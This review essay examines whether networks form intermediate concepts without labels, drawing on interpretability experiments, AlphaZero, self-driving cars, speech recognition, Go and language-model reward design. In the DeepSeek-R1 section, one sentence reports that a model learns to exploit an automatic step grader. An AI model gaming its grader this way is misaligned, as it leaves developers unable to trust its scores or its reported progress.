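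The substitute only approximates the original, so the researchers tested the path in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave other state capitals. When they replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give, because changing the intermediate concept changed the answer as we would expect if the model reasoned in two steps.

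Lindsey and colleagues chose examples where the method worked. They estimate that the method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captures only a small part of what the model does. The experiment shows that a network can use an intermediate concept without writing it down, but not how often this happens.

"Texas" is also unusual among unlabelled concepts, because a language model trains by predicting the next word of ordinary text, and that word is sometimes "Texas". The model had targets for this concept in other sentences, though not as a step in this question. AlphaZero never had a target for a pin or a threat, so it is the better test of whether concepts appear without labels. The Dallas experiment is more informative about reuse, since the model applied a concept it had learned elsewhere.

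### Which concepts appear first

McGrath and colleagues found that many of the chess concepts AlphaZero learned became easier to read from its network at around 32,000 training steps. Early in training, the count of pieces best predicted the network's evaluation of a position, while king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run went almost the same way.

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, used simpler data to study what sets the order. They trained an image generator on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for small blue ones. For each concept they defined a "concept signal",

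σ_i = |∂G(z)/∂z_i|,

where G is the process that turns concept values z, such as colour and size, into an image. The signal measures how much the image changes when the concept does. Increasing the contrast between red and blue made the model learn colour sooner, and increasing the difference in size made it learn size sooner.

When the size signal was much stronger, the model at first generated small red circles when prompted for small blue ones, because it had learned to control size but not yet colour. Later in training, it shifted fairly suddenly towards the correct combination. If training had stopped early, the model would have failed on the new combination, even though longer training on the same images would have fixed this.

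Park and colleagues could make the model produce the correct images by altering its internal activity, well before it produced them when prompted. A test of behaviour alone can therefore miss a concept that a network has already formed.

The generator received the colour and size of every training image as input, so these experiments are better evidence about the order in which a network learns concepts than about how it discovers them. The signal measures changes in the image because the model's task is to reproduce images. For a classifier, the equivalent would be how much a concept reduces the error in the final answer, as in the theory of staircase functions.

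*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a method for following concepts in language models during training. The method learns one set of features for several saved versions of a model, so researchers can see which features appear, persist or vanish. It also estimates how much each feature affects the model's answers.

### The same picture from different parts

The evidence so far suggests that end-to-end training often forms recognisable concepts. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that this training may still organise them badly. The paper compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so every internal unit has a value at every pixel and can be viewed as a picture.

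One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing favourites among randomly altered versions. Researchers trained a second network with the same layered architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The two pictures look identical. In the bred network, units are symmetrical from an early layer, and some correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, the two sides of the skull have little in common until the final layer. Changing one weight in the bred network can open the mouth, while changing a weight in the trained one smears the picture.

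Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts do the same job, such as drawing each side of a symmetrical face, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other. They also examined combinations of units and random directions of change in the weights, to check that the disorder was not just an artefact of looking at units one by one.

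However, the comparison gives Picbreeder an advantage. Its users chose among altered images, so they selected for networks that change in appealing ways, which is what the experiment with single weights measures. Nothing rewarded the trained network for changing this way. It also had only one skull to draw, and enough units to draw each half separately. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might produce a single representation of symmetry, but they did not test this.

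Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is weaker still. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for counting different things. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They reply that better behaviour could hide the same internal disorder, since the trained network's skull looks perfect too. That is possible, but it means that only inspecting the network, not checking its answers, can provide evidence against their hypothesis.

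The researchers trace the difference partly to the order of learning. Among the bred skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared long before the skull, and a face-like pattern with eyes and a mouth also came before it. A language model trains on calculus and arithmetic at the same time, so it may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has a general method. But they doubt that arranging the data by hand would be enough, because nobody could make the billions of choices involved.

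### When the internal structure matters

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether two networks with the same outputs respond differently to new training. Their simplest target is the absolute value of x. A hand-built network computes it as

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x),

and a later weight scales both halves together. The researchers retrained this network on positive numbers only, gradually lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and then raising it back to 1. After 20 such cycles, they measured how well it still handled negative numbers. The hand-built network had forgotten much less than networks that had learned the function by gradient descent.

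The advantage required the new data to change in small steps, and it disappeared when the researchers retrained the networks on a sawtooth pattern that did not fit the symmetry. Picbreeder networks also forgot less than trained ones on four image tasks, such as opening the skull's mouth, but all the networks forgot a lot when the task was to paint an X on one side of the face.

This test measures entanglement more than fracture. A network with completely separate weights for positive and negative numbers would also pass, because training on positive numbers would not change the weights for negative numbers. But unlike a network with a shared weight, it would not transfer the new slope to negative numbers.

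Gradient descent can also find regular structure. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical account, accepts that many networks resemble a patchwork but points out that some discover simple structures that apply throughout their domain. For example, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a small Transformer on part of the table for division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. It fitted the training examples within 1,000 steps but solved new ones only after about 79,000. In between, regular patterns slowly formed in its internal activity.

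They then got the Transformer to generalise sooner without naming any concepts. A second network learns to compress and reconstruct the Transformer's internal activity, and the Transformer trains both to answer correctly and to make that activity easy to reconstruct. This favours regular patterns, because they are easier to compress. In the median run, the Transformer needed about a twelfth as many steps to generalise as with a standard penalty on large weights alone. Needing fewer steps is different from needing fewer examples, and the second network needs training too.

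### Many routes to one function

A low final error cannot settle which intermediate quantities a network computes. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, showed this with about the simplest task possible, returning the input unchanged. For a single number, their two-layer network is

f(x) = (1 + w₂)(1 + w₁)x.

The first layer can multiply x by any nonzero a = 1 + w₁, as long as the second multiplies by 1/a. If a = 2, for instance, the intermediate value is twice the input and the second layer halves it. There are infinitely many such solutions, and all have the same average error.

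Gradient descent still prefers some of them. The training labels contain random noise, so even a perfect network gets a non-zero gradient from each example. With inputs and noise of variance 1, the average squared length of that gradient is

4(a² + 1/a²),

which is 17 at a = 2 and falls to its minimum of 8 at a = 1 or a = −1. Because training takes steps of finite size, it behaves roughly as if it had a small extra penalty on this quantity. In the experiments, the weights first reached a correct solution and then drifted to one of the two minima.

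With several numbers at once, the preferred solution depends on the noise in their labels. If one number's labels have 16 times the noise variance of another's, the first layer should stretch that number twice as much, and the second layer should undo the difference. Rewriting each table of weights as a product of two tables changed the preferred solution again. The trained networks closely matched these predictions, although Arditi and colleagues did not prove that training must end at the preferred solution.

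The noise and the way the weights are written both affect the network's internal steps, although neither is related to the task. But the network is linear, and its task has no useful intermediate concept to find. The two AlphaZero runs developed very similar concepts, which suggests that a demanding task can considerably narrow the choice of concepts.

### People and models predict the next move

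When researchers cannot look inside a model, they can test whether it behaves as if it had a concept. Treger and Ullman, whose own networks learned from labelled icons, also tested 200 people and eight large vision-language models with no special training for the task on short videos. In half the videos, a person or animal moves to one of two objects. In the rest, a pendulum pushes something like a ball towards one of them. The objects then swap places, and the viewer chooses between two pictures of what happens next. As in the networks' training tasks, an animate actor is expected to go to the same object as before, and an inanimate one to the same side.

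Each person watched one video, and each model saw all 200. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of expected answers. The last column shows how many percentage points more often the viewer chose the same object for animate than for inanimate actors.

| Viewer | Animate | Inanimate | Effect of actor type |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 81 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 | −12 |
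| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 | −5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 | 42 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 | −3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 | 73 |

Newer models generally did better. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 with animate actors and, by two points, GPT-5.2 with inanimate ones. The last column makes the trend clearer, because a viewer who always chose the same side would score 0 and 100 without distinguishing the actors. Claude Opus 4.6 strongly favoured one side but still treated the two kinds of actor differently. The weaker model in each pair showed no reliable difference.

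Treger and Ullman contrast large models, which train on up to trillions of words and billions of captioned images, with infants, who reach about 75 per cent in a similar animate task at six to nine months. The models do train on far more data, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus did not differ significantly from people in either condition, so the results no longer suggest that models trained without a separate animacy stage fail to make the distinction.

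The test cannot show how the successful models make their predictions. Every inanimate video contains a pendulum, so a model could associate pendulums with repeated movement, regardless of whether the actor is alive. Woodward's experiments are also well known, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them. An intervention like the one on "Texas" could show whether a model's prediction depends on an internal representation of animacy.

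There seem to be no results for later models on this exact test. The nearest evidence is from *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine leading models on animations of moving triangles. People often describe such triangles as having intentions, such as trying to trick each other. The models attributed intentions less than typical adults do in animations designed to suggest mental states, but were close to typical adults when the animations showed simple goals or random movement. Treger and Ullman's videos test simple goals, so the two sets of results are compatible.

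## The record of deployed systems

Companies have deployed both concept-based and end-to-end systems at larger scales than any controlled experiment. However, two self-driving cars differ in their sensors, training data, budgets and engineers as well as in their structure, so structure may explain little of the difference in their performance. A deployed system mainly shows that a design can work and roughly how much data it took.

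### Self-driving cars

A traditional self-driving system uses a chain of separate modules to detect the objects around the car, predict where they will go, plan a path, and turn that path into steering and braking. Programmers decide what information passes between the modules. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the record for a nearby vehicle might contain its type, its speed and whether its turn signal is on. Engineers can test each module separately, but later modules never receive anything the record leaves out. A pure end-to-end system instead uses one network to turn camera images into steering and acceleration.

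Tesla switched from a modular design to an end-to-end one. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the modular version was much easier to debug, but that human values were very hard to write as code. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* gives his example of a driver choosing between going through a puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane to avoid it. Tesla's network learns such choices from recordings of human drivers.

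天天值得买 (2026), in *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解*, describes Elluswamy's talk at a computer vision conference in June 2026. Seven cameras each record 36 five-megapixel frames a second, and the network uses the last 30 seconds. This input contains about 1.5 billion patches of 5×5 pixels, which Elluswamy rounds up to 2 billion. The network outputs two numbers, the next steering and acceleration commands. Tesla relies on its fleet for enough data to learn this mapping, and by the time of the talk its customers had driven 10.8 billion miles with the system on.

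The same network also outputs which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, which objects and traffic signals it detects, and a verbal explanation of its decision. Tesla presents these outputs as a way to inspect the model. If Tesla trains them on labels, as developers normally do, that training is also concept supervision. The network can compute the steering command without using them, so the design resembles the multitask model that Koh and colleagues used as a control.

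Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines end-to-end training with intermediate concepts. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) to locate objects. Another, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. A third predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Training adjusts all the components together to reduce errors in the output. The system also produces explicit representations of objects, attributes and road layouts, and a separate layer in the car checks each path. In an interview quoted by Understanding AI, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo says developers can have modules and still train end to end.

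Of the other two companies, Wayve is closer to end-to-end training than this hybrid, and Mobileye is closer to the traditional design. Wayve, a British company, trains a single network for the whole driving task, although Understanding AI notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" about which it has published little. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, along with hand-written safety rules. In January 2026, the company said it was adding a slower reasoning layer above its fast driving decisions (Schwiger, *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2026).

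Waymo has the strongest published record. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven over 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, with 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes, depending on severity, than average human drivers in the same cities. Tesla's driverless service is much smaller. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that it operated in six US metropolitan areas in October 2026, mostly in small zones and on slower roads, and with safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area.

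These records can't settle the argument about structure, because Waymo's cars have lidar and radar while Tesla's rely on cameras. In a list of lessons published in August, Waymo warned against networks that turn raw images directly into steering commands, but also against relying on cameras alone and trying to turn a driver-assistance system into a driverless one (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*).

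*EMMA* (Hwang and colleagues, 2024) offers a better comparison. It describes a research prototype that adapts Gemini to plan a car's path, detect objects and map the road from camera images. A single model trained on all three tasks did better at each than a model trained on that task alone. As in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, the extra labels helped a model that did not have to base its answer on them.

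### Driving in a new city

Wayve has made the most specific claims about how much data a system needs in a new place. Its British-trained system at first performed worse in the United States than at home. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, 100 hours of American driving data improved it fivefold, and a further 400 hours led to a 40-fold improvement. Automotive World reports that the company collected these 500 hours in eight weeks and that the system came close to its British performance. EVMagz reports that performance in Japan doubled within a month when only 1 per cent of the data was local.

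Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes testing one model in 90 cities without retraining it. Wayve had no earlier data from 14 per cent of the cities (about 13) and only sparse data from partners for another 47 per cent. The company raised the total to over 500 cities in a press release that Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan carried in February 2026.

A human supervised the driving in the 90 cities, and Wayve does not report how often that person had to take over. The fivefold improvement is hard to interpret without the starting rate of mistakes. The 500 hours were added to a large collection of earlier driving, so they show how quickly a trained network adapts, as do the near-perfect scores that Treger and Ullman's networks reached after retraining.

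General Motors' *Compound AI* makes nearly the opposite claim, that adding structure to an end-to-end system gives a higher performance floor with less data. Testing either claim would require training both designs on the same recordings and driving them through the same unfamiliar streets, and no company seems to have published such a test.

### Rare events

In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), two of Mobileye's leaders, give a theoretical reason to expect end-to-end driving to need too much training data. Their 2016 bound on component failures concerned testing rather than training. They start from the observation that the error of large models falls slowly, in proportion to T^(−α) for T training examples, with α often below 0.1. At α = 0.1, reducing the error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ takes 10⁴⁰ times as much data.

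That figure depends heavily on the exponent. They cite the Chinchilla scaling law for language models, but Hoffmann and colleagues, who published it in 2022, fitted an exponent of 0.28 for data, after subtracting the loss that no model can avoid. With that exponent, the same improvement takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ times as much data, which is still impossible to collect. A law fitted to text also may not describe driving failures at all.

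Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, try to explain the slow progress. Suppose a rare situation makes up a fraction p of the training examples. After T steps it has pushed the relevant weight in the right direction by an amount proportional to pT. Meanwhile, common situations with several acceptable actions push that weight about at random, because each recording shows only one driver's choice. With d input dimensions, these pushes add up to about √(T/d), so the ratio of signal to noise is

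p√(Td).

For this to reach 1, training needs about 1/(dp²) steps. With p = 10⁻⁶ and d = 1,000, that is a billion steps, in which the rare situation appears about 1,000 times. A situation ten times rarer needs 100 times as many steps.

The argument may be too pessimistic. In the network that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct as the correct solution, the unit that handles a rare situation is switched off in common ones, so common examples would no longer disturb it. The noise from them should therefore matter most early in training, before the units have specialised. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that their analysis does not rule out end-to-end learning.

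Concept labels should help because they are less ambiguous than actions. There may be several acceptable ways to drive past a pedestrian, but only one right answer to whether a pedestrian is there. A network trained only on actions can also learn to stop when other cars stop, without detecting why they stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list labels for objects, maps and occupied space as one way to strengthen the training signal.

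They also use concepts to choose the data. An AI agent called Meteor examines the driving model's mistakes and names a type of situation that might explain them, such as a fallen motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic. It then finds or generates variations and checks that the model fails on those too. If s is a named situation, G(s) its variations and θ the model's weights, the aim is

min over θ of max over s of E[error on G(s)].

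Ordinary training minimises the average error, and rare situations contribute almost nothing to that average. This method concentrates on the worst situation that the agent can identify. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue for it but don't measure how much data it saves.

### Go and chess

The Go programs from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offer a cleaner comparison, because the same group removed one human contribution after another. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned in stages (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). One network was first trained to predict human moves from about 160,000 games, then improved through self-play. A second network was then trained to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. The input included hand-chosen concepts such as liberties,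 the empty points next to a group of stones.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games and took little more than the positions of the stones as input. One network learned both to choose moves and to predict the winner. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero (2018) applied the same method to chess and trained on 44 million games. A person who played five games a day for 20 years would play 36,500, about one for every 1,200 that AlphaZero played.

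Removing the training on human games did not clearly increase the amount of data used, since AlphaGo had used more self-play games just to learn to predict the winner. But AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations to choose each move, so its games took far more computation to produce. Board games also suit this approach because their rules provide a perfect simulator, which can generate unlimited games.

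Intermediate targets still helped later programs. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, David Wu (2019) trained a program called KataGo to predict the final score and which player would own each point at the end of the game, as well as the winner and the best move. Without the score and ownership targets, training took over 50 per cent more computation. The labels for these targets took no extra work to collect, because they can be read off the final board.

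### Speech without phonemes

A traditional speech recogniser turns audio into phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), uses a pronunciation dictionary to turn those into words, and chooses among likely sentences with a language model. *Deep Speech* (Hannun and colleagues, 2014) removed the phonemes and the dictionary and trained one network to turn audio into letters. The network needed thousands of hours of transcribed speech. In its successor, *Deep Speech 2* (2015), raising the training data from 120 to 12,000 hours cut the share of wrong words from 29 to 8.5 per cent.

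*RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech* (Lüscher et al., 2019) compared the two approaches on the same recordings. With 960 hours of training speech, the traditional design made 15 per cent fewer errors than the end-to-end one on clear recordings and 40 per cent fewer on difficult ones. With 100 hours, its advantage was larger. This is some of the best evidence from practical systems that hand-built intermediate stages reduce the amount of training data needed.

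The advantage did not last. *SpecAugment* (2019), published at about the same time, closed most of the gap without any new speech, by hiding random parts of each recording during training. *wav2vec 2.0* (2020) then let end-to-end recognisers learn from very few transcripts, but only by using a huge amount of untranscribed speech. After training on 53,000 hours of it, the model needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach an error of 8.2 per cent on the difficult recordings.

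Varied data also improved performance on unfamiliar recordings. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained the Whisper model on 680,000 hours of captioned audio. They compared it with a wav2vec 2.0 model that was equally accurate on one collection of recordings. Neither model used phoneme labels, and Whisper made 55 per cent fewer errors on average on other collections.

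### Language models that write out steps

Language models have features of both approaches. Each is a single network with no modules for named concepts, but it can write out intermediate steps, and its developers can reward either those steps or only the final answer.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) made the best-known case for rewarding steps. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems as right, wrong or neutral. The researchers trained one model to grade steps and another to judge whole solutions by their final answers, then used each to pick the best of many attempts at a new problem. The step grader's choice was right 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the final-answer grader. The gap was wider on recent science and mathematics exams that neither grader had trained on, at 72.9 against 63.8 per cent.

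The two graders had trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which both trained on the same solutions, labelled by a large grader instead of people. Step labels still gave better results at every amount of data. But both experiments tested how well a grader chooses among finished solutions, not how well a model learns to solve problems from the grader's rewards.

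*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed how far a model could get with rewards for final answers. For each problem, its first version, R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts and received a reward r for each, mainly for a correct answer. The training signal for attempt i was

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

and it applied to every token of the attempt. If four of the 16 attempts are right and correctness is the only reward, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, including any good steps in it. R1-Zero's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to over 70 per cent.

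DeepSeek also tried grading steps, but reported that steps are hard to define, that judging them automatically is unreliable, and that a model learns to exploit the grader. The outcome is consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem that step-by-step grades are not essential when the data already contain the steps. R1-Zero had learned from a vast amount of text, including many worked solutions, before it received any rewards. The final R1 model also trained on thousands of worked examples.

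Outcome rewards work only if the model sometimes succeeds. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, a set of 16 attempts includes a correct answer only 1.6 per cent of the time, and when every attempt is wrong, there are no differences in correctness for the model to learn from. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, stresses that models may make hundreds to thousands of attempts at a task that a student practises once or twice, and that they often need worked examples from experts before they succeed at all.

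Later work has partly returned to checking the reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) notes that a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and that many proofs have no numerical answer to check. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to grade the rigour of whole proofs and used its grades as rewards. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, using extensive computation at test time.

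### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether such models can cope with unfamiliar tasks. The model plays small games without being told the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, work out what its actions do and then plan. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. When the benchmark launched, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every game and that leading models scored below 1 per cent.

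Eight months later the scores were much higher. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results ARC Prize verified for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, gives the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Standard setup (%) | Setup adapted to the model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
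| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | – |

The standard setup is the fairer basis for comparing models. Astra's two scores differ by 30 points because of the software around the model, so the perfect score is a result of the model and that software together.

These results are strong evidence that general-purpose models can learn the rules of a new game in few actions, without an object module or labels for the game's concepts. They do not show how the models acquired that ability. Developers may have trained them on many similar games, and the models can write out their reasoning as they play. The score also leaves out training data, because it counts only actions within a game.

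### Do models still learn less efficiently than people?

Dwarkesh argues that models remain far less efficient than people, and that most recent progress comes from more and better data. He estimates that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, which is the upper end of his range. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens would see 100,000 times as many.

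For driving, he compares a teenager's 20 or so hours of practice with the data used to train Waymo's and Tesla's systems. He estimates that the systems use three to four orders of magnitude more data, even when the teenager's 16 years of experience are counted. Tesla's mileage gives a similar figure. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 10.8 billion miles take 360 million hours, about 3,900 times the waking hours in 16 years. The true ratio may be lower, because a company trains on only a selection of its recordings.

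Some people think the gap is smaller than it looks because the comparison sets an experienced person against a network that starts with random weights. A child's words come with sights, sounds and touch, and evolution supplies useful starting assumptions. Dwarkesh accepts that sensory data could raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but says that people who are blind or deaf receive much less of it and are just as intelligent. He also argues that the genome is too small to store a trained network. It has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 0.75 gigabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes. This rules out inheriting a finished set of weights, but inheriting a much smaller set of good starting assumptions could still greatly reduce the data a person needs.

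Another reply is that larger models need less data, and that the brain has more connections than today's models have weights. The Chinchilla law gives the loss of a model with N weights and D tokens of training data as

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where E, A and B are constants. When developers divide computation between N and D in the best way, the weights term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the weights term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the total loss. The data could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Dwarkesh rounds this to ten and concludes that size cannot close the gap. The conclusion holds for training methods like those behind the law, which used mostly fresh text. It may not hold for methods designed for scarce data, such as the ones that did best in the BabyLM Challenge.

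The two sides also measure different things. The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that a trained model can learn a new game almost as quickly as a person. But it does not normally keep what it learned. Dupoux and colleagues stress that AI models learn essentially nothing once deployed, so experts have to collect new data and retrain them, whereas children go on learning from whatever they encounter. They also think larger training sets cannot fully prepare a model for real life, because it keeps changing and always produces new cases.

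Experiments with video games suggest that much of people's speed in learning a new game comes from concepts they already have. Dubey and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, redrew a simple game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders, keys and monsters. The rules stayed the same, but the time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to over 20.

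Giving a program similar concepts can make it learn quickly too. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis et al., 2021) describes a program that starts with general concepts of objects, physical interactions, agents and goals. It learned 90 simple video games about as efficiently as people, within minutes of play. But the games' software gave it the type and position of every object, so it didn't have to find them in the pixels.
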